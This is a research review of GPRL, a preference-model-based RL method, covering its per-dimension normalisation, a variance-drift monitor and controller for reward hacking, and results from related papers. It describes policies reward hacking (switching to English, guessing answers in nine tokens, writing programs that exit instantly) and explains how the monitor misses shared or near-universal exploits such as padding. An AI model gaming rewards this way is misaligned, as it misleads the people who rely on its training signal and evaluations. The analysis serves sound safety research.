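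Keeping the dimensions separate does not recover the cycles that GPO loses. A balanced cycle within one dimension still has row averages of zero, so the dimension contributes nothing. A slightly unbalanced cycle is worse, because its row averages might be as small as 0.01 and step 5 scales them up to full size. The policy then learns from the small imbalance instead of the large wins and losses that make up the cycle.

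### An example with three responses

Suppose a group has three responses, A, B and C, and the GPM has two dimensions with weights of 1. In dimension one, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and A beats C by 0.4. In dimension two, A loses to both of the others by 0.02, and B and C tie. The row averages and the results are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, dimension one | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
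| Average score, dimension two | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain sum | 0.28 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| Normalised, dimension one | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Normalised, dimension two | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPRL advantage | −0.19 | 0.71 | −0.52 |

Plain addition favours A by a wide margin, and GRPO on those sums would give advantages of about 1.20, 0.04 and −1.25. GPRL instead favours B and makes A slightly less likely.

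The GPM itself prefers A. Its total score for A is 0.18 against B and 0.38 against C, so at a temperature of 0.1 it predicts that people would choose A over B 86% of the time and over C 98% of the time. If the policy could write only these three responses, the Nash equilibrium under this GPM would be to write A every time, but GPRL's first update moves the policy away from that equilibrium. GPRL therefore optimises a different objective from the GPM's preferences, one that weights every dimension equally no matter how much each affects the GPM's predictions.

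Whether this is an improvement depends on what the dimensions represent. If dimension one mostly tracks length and dimension two tracks factual accuracy, GPRL has kept length from outweighing accuracy, as Umer and colleagues intend. But GPRL has let noise outweigh accuracy if dimension one tracks accuracy and dimension two is noise. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so the result would be the same if those in dimension two were a thousand times smaller. Wang and colleagues found that GRPO has the same problem with small differences, but in GPRL it can occur in each dimension separately. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation will amplify whatever biases the GPM has.

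### Earlier uses of separate normalisation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had already normalised several rewards separately before adding them, for tasks such as calling software tools, where one reward checks correctness and another checks format. Its main argument is that adding the rewards first can hide how much better one response is than another, not that one reward can drown out another. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, and the second response fails both checks. If the first response passes both, the totals are 2 and 0. If it passes only one, they are 1 and 0. GRPO gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 in both cases. Normalising each reward separately gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case, so a response that is better on both checks is reinforced more strongly.

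GPRL's advantages are likewise large when the dimensions agree about a group and small when they disagree, as they mostly do in the example above. This seems sensible, since agreement between dimensions is some evidence that a response really is better.

However, after adding up the normalised rewards, GDPO normalises the totals again over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. GPRL leaves out this step. Liu and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge without it. In GPRL with three dimensions and weights of 1, the typical advantage is about 1.7 times GRPO's if the dimensions are uncorrelated, and 3 times if they agree completely. The KL coefficient starts at 0.01 either way, so adding dimensions also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Umer and colleagues argue that any improvement over k = 1 must come from the multi-dimensional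 structure because the optimiser is the same, but the relatively weaker KL penalty is another possible cause.

Separate normalisation also can't prioritise one quality over another. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, train on tasks with both a correctness check and a learned score for reasoning quality, and they want every correct response to get a larger advantage than every incorrect one. They point out that GDPO doesn't guarantee this. Their method ranks responses by correctness first and uses the learned score only to order responses that are equally correct. In their illustration with six responses, the one with the highest learned score is wrong and gets an advantage of −0.4, whereas ranking by that score alone would give it the maximum of 2. This method can't easily be used in GPRL because it requires knowing which dimension should come first, and a GPM's dimensions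 have no labels.

### The weights that the experiments left out

The weights λ_l(x) could in principle determine how much each dimension counts. In Zhang and colleagues' GPM, a gate computes them from the prompt, so accuracy might count more for a medical question and style more for a poem. The GPRL paper's abstract describes these prompt-dependent weights as part of the method.

The reported experiments did not use prompt-dependent weights. The settings in the paper's third version list the weights as uniform (λ_l(x) = 1 for every prompt) and the part of the model that computes them from the prompt as disabled. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark results whether prompt-dependent weights help.

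This matters more in GPRL than it would in GPO. Without the gate, a GPM can still give a dimension small scores on prompts where it is unimportant, by placing the responses close together in that dimension's plane or close to its centre. GPO's average would preserve this information, but GPRL's normalisation erases it, and weights fixed at 1 don't restore it. In the reported runs, all three dimensions therefore had the same influence on every prompt until the controller intervened, except where a dimension's scores were all equal.

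Umer and colleagues included their code with the submission and say they will release it publicly. Once it is public, switching the gate back on would be a natural first experiment.

### The drift monitor

The monitor is supposed to detect reward hacking from the GPM's scores alone, without a gold judge. It assumes that a policy that starts to exploit one dimension will write responses that differ mostly in that dimension. At training step t, it computes each dimension's share of the variance between responses:

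$$\alpha_l^{(t)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat s_l^{(i)}\big]}{\sum_{l'=1}^{k}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat s_{l'}^{(i)}\big]}$$

The variance is calculated across the responses to a single prompt. The monitor has to use the average scores from step 4, because after step 5 every dimension has a variance of 1 and the shares would always be equal. The formula covers only one prompt and doesn't specify how to combine the prompts in a batch.

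The drift is the KL divergence of the current shares from the shares at the start of training:

$$\mathcal D(t)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

The drift is zero if the shares haven't changed. The alarm threshold τ is 0.2 (unrelated to the GPM's temperature). If three dimensions start with equal shares, the drift crosses the threshold when one reaches about 64% of the variance and the other two fall to 18% each.

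Comparing against the starting shares requires a fixed scale. A GPM embedding has length 1, so every score in a single dimension lies between −1 and 1 whatever the policy writes. Umer and colleagues give the need for a fixed scale as the main practical reason for freezing the GPM, since retraining it along the way would make the starting shares meaningless. However, freezing the GPM also prevents training from correcting its errors on the new kinds of responses that the policy begins to write.

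### The controller

Each dimension has a multiplier m_l, which starts at 1, and its effective weight is m_l λ_l(x). While the drift is above the threshold, the controller changes the multipliers and the KL coefficient β:

$$m_l\leftarrow\mathcal N\!\left[m_l\left(\frac{\alpha_l^{(0)}}{\alpha_l^{(t)}+\varepsilon}\right)^{\gamma}\right],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\min(\kappa\beta,\ \beta_{\max})$$

Here 𝒩 rescales the multipliers to average 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The settings are γ = 0.5, κ = 1.5 and β_max = 0.20. A dimension loses weight if its share has grown and gains weight if its share has shrunk.

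Suppose the three shares started equal and are now 70%, 20% and 10%. The drift is 0.30, so the controller acts. If the shares then stay where they are, it acts again at each update:

| | Dimension one | Dimension two | Dimension three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Multiplier after one update | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| Multiplier after five updates | 0.02 | 0.45 | 2.53 |

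The corrections compound, so after five updates the controller has cut dimension one's weight to almost zero and given dimension three 84% of the total. Dimension three now dominates the advantage, though GPRL was designed to prevent any single dimension from doing so. The controller raised its weight only because the responses differed least in that dimension. If they differed little because the dimension is mostly noise, the policy is now learning mostly from noise.

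The KL coefficient rises quickly too. It starts at 0.01 and reaches the ceiling of 0.20 after eight updates above the threshold.

Once the drift is back at or below the threshold, the relaxation rule takes over:

$$m_l\leftarrow\delta m_l+(1-\delta),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\max(\beta_0,\ \delta\beta)$$

where δ = 0.99 and β₀ is the starting coefficient of 0.01. Each multiplier's distance from 1 halves about every 69 updates, and β needs about 300 updates to fall from its ceiling to its starting value. A brief alarm can therefore affect training for a long time. Umer and colleagues don't prove that this feedback loop settles down, and they warn that badly chosen settings could make the drift oscillate.

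Reweighting may also be a weak tool. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the policy often keeps maximising it unless the weights differ greatly. They had more success when they counted the easy reward only for responses that reached a set score on the hard one. In GPRL, step 5 also leaves the controller less to correct, because it stops a dimension with a large variance from having extra influence on the update.

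### What the monitor can miss

The monitor measures how much responses differ from one another, so it can't detect a change that they all share. In the GPM, a pairwise score depends on the angle between two points and on their distances from the centre. If every response's point rotates by 30° in one plane, no score in that dimension changes, so the advantages and the drift stay the same.

To see how a bad habit could spread, suppose a padded response beats an unpadded one by a fixed amount in dimension one. Suppose also that 12.5% of responses are padded at first, the three dimensions start with equal variance, and dimensions two and three never change. The variance in dimension one is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of padded responses.

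| Padded responses | Dimension one's share of variance | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33% | 0 |
| 50% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 87.5% | 33% | 0 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.26 |

The drift stays well below 0.2 while padding goes from rare to normal, and it is back at zero when seven responses in eight are padded. It triggers the controller only when almost every response is padded, and the controller then makes the problem worse by adding to the pressure against the few unpadded responses. Because dimension one's share has shrunk, the controller raises that dimension's multiplier to 1.87 and lowers the other two to 0.56. If a group of eight contains one unpadded response, that response gets about −2.6 in dimension one after normalisation, which the multiplier turns into about −5.

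If all the responses in a group become identical, every variance is zero and the formula for the shares is undefined, so Umer and colleagues set each share to 1/k. If the starting shares were close to equal, the monitor then shows almost no drift even though the policy has collapsed completely.

Ordinary learning can also set off the alarm. Umer and colleagues note that it concentrates variance in whichever dimension the prompts reward, such as faithfulness on factual prompts, so a very low threshold would hold back real progress.

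Their runs suggest that the alarm may come late. With the controller switched off, the drift at the end of the third epoch was 0.11 with the 8-billion-parameter GPM and 0.18 with the 2-billion-parameter one. Both are below the 0.2 threshold, although both policies' AlpacaEval scores had already begun to fall. These are only the final values, so the drift may have exceeded 0.2 earlier in those runs.

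Scoring new responses against saved ones from the starting model in each dimension separately would reveal a habit that the new responses share, which would appear as a growing lead in one dimension. Someone would still have to judge whether the lead came from better responses or from hacking.

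## Are several preference dimensions harder to exploit than one score?

Umer and colleagues argue that a scalar reward is unsuited to judging open-ended quality. Combining helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style into one number hides how they trade off, so training improves whichever quality the number is most sensitive to and lets the others decline. Suppose two responses both earn a reward of 5, one mostly for accuracy and the other mostly for length. Training on the total treats them alike, and if length is easier to add, the policy will add length. Separate scores at least keep the information training would need to distinguish them.

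### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Umer and colleagues cite a theoretical model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) to support the claim that any scalar score is an incomplete proxy. In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot has to trade some attributes against others. If its optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the robot can lower that attribute further to raise one in the objective.

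Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, its optimum raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, so utility is 14.1. During optimisation, utility rises at first and then falls, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss of utility has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and taking any attribute to an extreme eventually lowers utility.

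The harm in this model comes from omitting attributes, not from combining them into one score. True utility is a single number, and a robot that maximised it would do no damage. Scoring revenue and engagement separately would still omit the other two attributes. A GPM with three dimensions can be incomplete in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting the robot's impact on unmentioned attributes or letting the person keep updating the objective, whereas GPRL keeps its GPM frozen.

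### Proposition 2

Umer and colleagues' formal argument compares a balanced response with one that exploits a single dimension h. The exploiting response has the higher advantage in dimension h and the lower advantage in every other dimension. Proposition 2 says that GPRL gives it the lower total advantage if

$$\sum_{l\neq h}\lambda_l\big(\hat A_l^{\mathrm{bal}}-\hat A_l^{\mathrm{exp}}\big)\;>\;\lambda_h\big(\hat A_h^{\mathrm{exp}}-\hat A_h^{\mathrm{bal}}\big)$$

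The left side is what the exploit loses in the other dimensions, and the right side is what it gains in dimension h. Since GPRL's advantage is the weighted sum over dimensions, this condition is the conclusion with its terms rearranged. If an exploit gains 2 in one dimension and loses 1.2 in each of two others, the losses are larger, so GPRL gives the balanced response the higher advantage. If it loses only 0.6 in each, the exploit gets the higher advantage. The proposition doesn't establish which case is more common.

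Umer and colleagues say that normalisation makes the condition likely to hold because it limits how much any one dimension can contribute. In a group of eight, two responses can indeed differ by at most 4 in a normalised dimension. But normalisation also rescales the losses, and it shrinks them most in dimensions where the group varies widely.

They also say that the update then pushes the policy away from the exploit. This doesn't follow, because a lower advantage can still be positive. If the balanced response has an advantage of 1.0 and the exploit has an advantage of 0.5, training reinforces both.

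The contrast with scalar rewards is weaker still. Umer and colleagues point out that GRPO always favours an exploit if the scalar reward for it is higher. That is true, but it assumes that the scalar reward is already wrong. A scalar reward that added up the same qualities would also score an exploit lower if it gained 2 on one quality and lost 1.2 on each of two others. Proposition 2 therefore shows that GPRL can disagree with some scalar reward, but not which of them would be right.

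### What normalisation adds

GPRL also reduces each response to a single number before the policy learns from it. This number differs from an ordinary reward because the GPM can represent cycles, and because each dimension's influence depends on how much that dimension varies within the group, which no fixed score per response can reproduce.

Suppose response P scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, while response Q scores 0 and 1. With normalisation by dimension, the order of P and Q depends on the third response in their group:

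| Third response | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 9, warmth 0 | −0.97 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy 0, warmth 9 | 0.59 | −1.29 |

In the first group, accuracy varies widely, so P's lead of 3 has little effect and Q comes out ahead. In the second group, warmth varies widely, so P comes out ahead. Under GRPO with a fixed scalar reward, a third response can change the size of the advantages but never the order of P and Q. Several research teams have tested this kind of normalisation with ordinary scalar rewards, so their results show its effect without a GPM.

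### When one reward varies more than another

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward. Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding them, as GPRL does with its dimensions, and both correlations become 0.71.

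They tested it on translation into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o mini, which wasn't part of training, then compared each trained policy with its starting model. These are the win rates:

| Language and starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
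| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The Llama policies trained with GRPO are a clear case of reward hacking. The Japanese readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the policy learned to avoid them by answering in English. On the Chinese task, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

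Two further experiments suggest simpler explanations for the improvement. Ichihara and colleagues repaired the faulty reward by adding a large penalty for answering in the wrong language, which raised GRPO's win rate on the Chinese task with Llama from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, computed once on older data, also prevented the hacking, even though a sum of rewards on fixed scales is an ordinary scalar reward. They conclude that each reward needs a reasonable scale, which doesn't have to come from normalising within each group. They caution that the right scale differs between kinds of text, so fixed values can make training unstable.

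On general instructions, MO-GRPO avoided reward hacking by learning very little. One reward came from a reward model that gives long answers higher scores, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but no outside judge checked whether either policy wrote better answers.

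The MO-GRPO paper also includes a small artificial task in which a network chose among 50 options. Each of three rewards was an option's true value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. The reward that varied least was also by far the most accurate, so giving it more influence was bound to help. A GPM dimension that varies little may instead be the least informative.

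### Tasks with a correct answer

GDPO, the similar method of Liu and colleagues, produced modest gains in tool use. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8%, against 30.2% for GRPO. Mathematics gave a more mixed picture. The policies earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, and these were their accuracies on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

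| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but still finished below the starting model every time. Training curves for the smallest model show why. Under both methods, the policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped, though GDPO later recovered most of the loss. The 7-billion-parameter model exceeded its starting accuracy only when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward solely for correct answers, which raised accuracy to 57.7%.

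GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which is meant to preserve differences that adding the rewards first would hide. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, includes a proof that separate normalisation generally preserves them. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is an exception. Two responses pass only the first check and a third passes only the second, so all three have a total reward of 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would tell the responses apart. It does so within each reward, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites here, so they cancel when GDPO adds them.

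In a later comparison on programming, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined seven rewards and found little difference between GRPO and GDPO. The two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. The paper's own method scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO at every size. It adds the rewards first and changes only the number it divides the total by, so it ranks responses within a group exactly as a scalar reward would.

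### When the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on separate normalisation. It examines what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another, even if both are legitimate.

In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, one behaviour always earns an easy reward, such as one for brevity, and sometimes earns a hard one, such as one for correctness. A second behaviour is an attempt at the hard reward that sometimes fails. Suppose the first earns the brevity reward every time and the correctness reward 10% of the time, while the second earns the correctness reward 91% of the time and the brevity reward 10%. The first then has the higher average total, 1.10 against 1.01, although anyone who cares mainly about correctness would choose the second. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then leads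 to the first behaviour from any starting point. The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them.

The proof doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because its advantage isn't a function of a single combined reward. In the paper's numerical calculations, MO-GRPO also produced the easy behaviour when few responses could earn both rewards; otherwise, the outcome depended on the starting policy. In the experiments with language models, it failed like the other methods. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics, where pass@4 is the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in four attempts. The extra reward was given either for answers under 200 tokens or, as a deliberately faulty reward, for any negative final answer.

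| Training | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens with brevity reward | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, MO-GRPO's policy stopped working through problems and guessed an answer in about nine tokens. In programming, where the policy got extra reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, it mostly wrote programs that exited immediately. Normalising each reward separately equalises how much the rewards vary, but it doesn't change which one is easier to earn.

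Trust-Anchored Gating, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, first chooses one reward as the anchor. It trains a separate copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that moved its copy least from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that a reward with an easy shortcut will drag the policy into responses that the original would almost never write. In mathematics, the copies trained on the extra rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the method chose correctness in every case. The combined reward is then

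$$R = R_{\mathrm{anchor}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\mathrm{extra}}}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of its length, a long correct answer gets ½, and a short correct answer gets 1. Training with this reward nearly matched training on correctness alone and made responses 44% shorter.

The rewards in these experiments were pass-or-fail, and Li and colleagues chose the extra rewards to make shortcuts available, so GPRL's graded comparisons may not collapse as quickly. But a GPM dimension that tracks length would also be easier to raise than one that tracks accuracy. Gating, like G3PO's ranking, would be hard to add to GPRL because the dimensions have no labels. Gating would also need a standard for when a response satisfies the anchor, but a pairwise score measures only how a response compares with others.

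### Noise and shared errors

Equal influence is also a problem when a dimension has little useful variation left. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO ranks a less correct response above a more correct one because of tiny differences in a formatting score that is already close to its maximum. The paper's remedy is to reduce each reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. This beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, though each result came from one training run. GPRL couldn't use this remedy directly, because its scores always average zero within a group, so the average can't be used to tell when a quality has nearly reached its limit.

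*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents a more severe failure, in agents that earned a small extra reward for predictions. When this extra reward supplied most of the variation within a group, normalisation cancelled its coefficient. Across a tenfold range of coefficients, the largest advantages stayed at about 7 to 9, and training collapsed at every setting. Those groups pooled up to 200 steps, whereas in GPRL's groups of eight no normalised value can exceed 2.65. A proof in *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the same concern. It puts a lower limit on the error in GRPO's update for a prompt, and for a given amount of noise, this limit doubles when the reward variance halves.

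*What Broke & Why* (2026) includes training logs from four attempts at separate normalisation, none of which beat a baseline that gave extra rewards only for correct answers. The paper attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal, but of the other two runs, one crashed and the other ran out of memory.

Several dimensions also can't correct an error they all share. If padding raises a response's score in all three, the exploit has no losses to count under Proposition 2. Shared errors are quite likely, because one language model produces all of a GPM's dimensions and learns them from the same preference pairs. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of separately trained reward models reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared systematic errors. A GPM's dimensions are less independent than those models.

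### Do the dimensions correspond to qualities?

Zhang and colleagues say the GPM discovers its preference dimensions automatically. In a footnote, Umer and colleagues say their three dimensions specialise roughly in helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They don't report a test of these labels.

There is a mathematical reason for doubt. With equal weights, as in the reported GPRL runs, the preferences don't determine the dimensions. Take the points (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) that represent a response in two dimensions, and replace them, for every response, with

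$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1+a_2,\ b_1+b_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1-a_2,\ b_1-b_2)$$

Every embedding keeps its norm, and every total pairwise score stays the same. The new GPM therefore predicts the same probability for every pair and fits the preference data equally well. But each new dimension mixes the old ones, so if one used to track accuracy and the other response length, each now tracks a combination of the two.

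GPRL's advantages can change sign as a result. In the earlier example with three responses, GPRL gave A an advantage of −0.19 although the GPM preferred it. For suitable embeddings, the replacement moves all the scores into the first dimension and leaves the second at zero, and GPRL then gives A an advantage of 1.20. Two GPMs that agree about every pair of responses can thus push the policy in opposite directions, depending on how training arranged their dimensions. Unequal weights from the gate would rule out many such replacements, because mixing two dimensions with different weights generally changes the GPM's overall scores.

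A researcher could easily test the labels by editing responses to change one quality at a time, for example by adding a factual error or a paragraph of padding, and checking which dimension's score changes. Repeating this with GPMs trained from different random starting points would show whether the same dimensions appear each time.

Another approach is to choose dimensions that have a meaning from the start. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model proposes the dimensions and describes both ends of each. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model then learns from people's choices.

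## What did the General Preference Reinforcement Learning experiments find?

Umer and colleagues report that GPRL clearly beat GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model after three epochs of training, and that it kept its gains for five epochs. But without the drift controller, GPRL's policies got worse after the second epoch, so a general preference model with several dimensions didn't prevent over-optimisation by itself.

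### The set-up

Umer and colleagues trained their main policies from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For preference models, they used a Bradley-Terry model and a GPM with k = 3, each in 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. These were trained on Skywork-Reward, the dataset Zhang and colleagues had used for their own preference models. The prompts for policy training came from UltraFeedback, and the policy wrote eight responses of up to 512 tokens to each.

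The GRPO baseline used the same settings, with the Bradley-Terry model as its reward. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows the main results. For SPPO it lists the policy with the highest length-controlled win rate, and for GPO the one with the highest raw win rate.

| Method | Preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
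| DPO | None | 40.30 | 37.90 | 1,837 |
| SimPO | None | 44.70 | 40.50 | 1,825 |
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| GPO | GPM, 2 billion | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry, 2 billion | 39.87 | 38.21 | 1,925 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
| GPRL | GPM, 2 billion | 51.08 | 45.21 | 1,699 |
| GPRL | GPM, 8 billion | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

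SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. Both train on fixed preference pairs, so neither uses a preference model during training.

With the larger preference models, GPRL led GRPO by 14.59 points after the length correction and by 7.82 before it. GPRL's raw win rate was almost the same as GPO's (48.33% against 48.25%), although its answers were 38% shorter. GPRL's advantage over that GPO policy therefore comes almost entirely from the length correction, though readers who prefer short answers may still consider it a real advantage.

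### What happened over five epochs?

The main evidence on reward hacking comes from longer runs, in which Umer and colleagues trained GPRL for five epochs with and without the controller. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| GPM and controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion, on | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
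| 8 billion, off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion, on | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, both policies improved for two epochs and then declined, by 9.35 points with the smaller GPM and 8.10 with the larger one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with scalar rewards. Both drops are much too large to be explained by AlpacaEval's limited number of instructions. The *SimPO* paper (2024) reports a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for policies that score at this level.

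The policies that declined were trained with every part of GPRL except the controller, including a three-dimensional GPM and separate normalisation of each dimension. If the decline is reward hacking, those two features at most delayed it.

This is probably reward hacking, but the experiments don't quite establish it. GPRL's average score is always zero, so there is no rising reward to confirm it. Umer and colleagues could have used the GPM to compare responses from the fifth epoch with responses from the second. If the GPM preferred the later responses and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the earlier ones, the policy would be exploiting the GPM. If both preferred the earlier ones, the cause would more likely be general damage from long training.

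With the 8-billion-parameter GPM and no controller, the average response length was 1,718 characters after one epoch and 1,742 after three, so the policy didn't at first decline by padding its answers. We don't know what else changed, because the paper doesn't analyze the declining policy's responses. It also reports scores for all five epochs only on AlpacaEval, and doesn't explain how a three-epoch learning-rate schedule was extended to five.

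Umer and colleagues don't report a matching curve for GRPO with a scalar reward, which is the comparison that matters most. They write that GRPO peaked before the third epoch and then fell to 41.92, but they don't report the peak. In an appendix they give 43.18 for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, without explaining the difference. If 43.18 was the peak, GRPO had lost only 1.26 points by the third epoch, while GPRL without the controller had lost 3.08. The results therefore show that GPRL reached a much higher score before its score fell, but not that a scalar reward is easier to over-optimise than a GPM.

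### Did the controller prevent the decline?

By the fifth epoch, the policies with the controller were ahead by 8.65 points with the larger GPM and 10.91 points with the smaller one. This is strong evidence that something in those runs prevented the decline, but it is less clear that the controller prevented it in the way Umer and colleagues describe.

The timing of the score differences makes them hard to attribute to the controller, which acts only when the drift exceeds 0.2. With the larger GPM and no controller, the drift was 0.02 after one epoch, 0.04 after two, 0.11 after three and 0.27 after five. If the drift rose smoothly, a controller would not have acted during the first three epochs. The runs with and without it would then have had identical settings, and their scores should have differed only by chance. Yet the run with the controller was 1.96 points behind after two epochs and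 3.67 ahead after three. The smaller GPM shows a similar mismatch, with a gain of 3.95 points by the third epoch even though its final drift was 0.18, below the threshold.

One explanation is that these gaps are mostly chance. Another is that the drift briefly exceeded 0.2 during training and had fallen again by the end of the epoch. That is plausible because the monitor estimates each variance from only eight responses. The results for different thresholds give the second explanation some support:

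| Threshold | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Final drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 1,538 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 1,571 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 56.51 | 1,600 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 1,684 | 0.08 |
| Controller off | 52.84 | 1,742 | 0.11 |

The average length falls steadily as the threshold falls, as one might expect if a lower threshold makes the controller act more often. But for the threshold of 0.40 to have had any effect, the drift must have spiked to almost four times the highest final value in the table. The paper doesn't include a record of when the controller acted, which would show whether it did.

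Umer and colleagues argue that the result at 0.05 was poor because early correction keeps the policy from learning what the prompts legitimately reward. They add that the answers were about as long as a barely trained model's. But the answers at 0.05 averaged 1,538 characters, which isn't close to the starting model's average of 1,959, as measured by Zhang and colleagues, or to GPRL's average of 1,721 after one epoch.

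The controller also tightens the KL penalty whenever it reweights the dimensions, and no experiment separates the two effects. A GRPO run with a scalar reward and a larger KL coefficient might also have avoided the decline. One sign that the KL penalty isn't the whole explanation is that lower thresholds made the policy's answers even shorter, whereas a stronger penalty should keep them closer to the starting model's length.

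With the larger GPM, stopping early would have worked nearly as well as using the controller. The best policy without the controller scored 55.92, after two epochs, and the best with it scored 56.84, after four, a difference that could be due to chance. With the smaller GPM, the gap between the best policies was 2.46 points. The controller's practical advantage is that it needs no outside judge, while early stopping needs one to detect when the policy has peaked.

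### Which parts of GPRL produced the gain?

The ablations, in which Umer and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, let us divide up the 14.59-point lead over GRPO. These figures are for the 8-billion-parameter preference models after three epochs:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.92 | – |
| GPRL, k = 1 | 44.21 | +2.29 |
| GPRL, k = 3, controller off | 52.84 | +8.63 |
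| GPRL, k = 3, controller on | 56.51 | +3.67 |

The run with k = 1 had the controller on, but the controller can't have had any effect. A single dimension always has 100% of the variance, so the drift is always zero.

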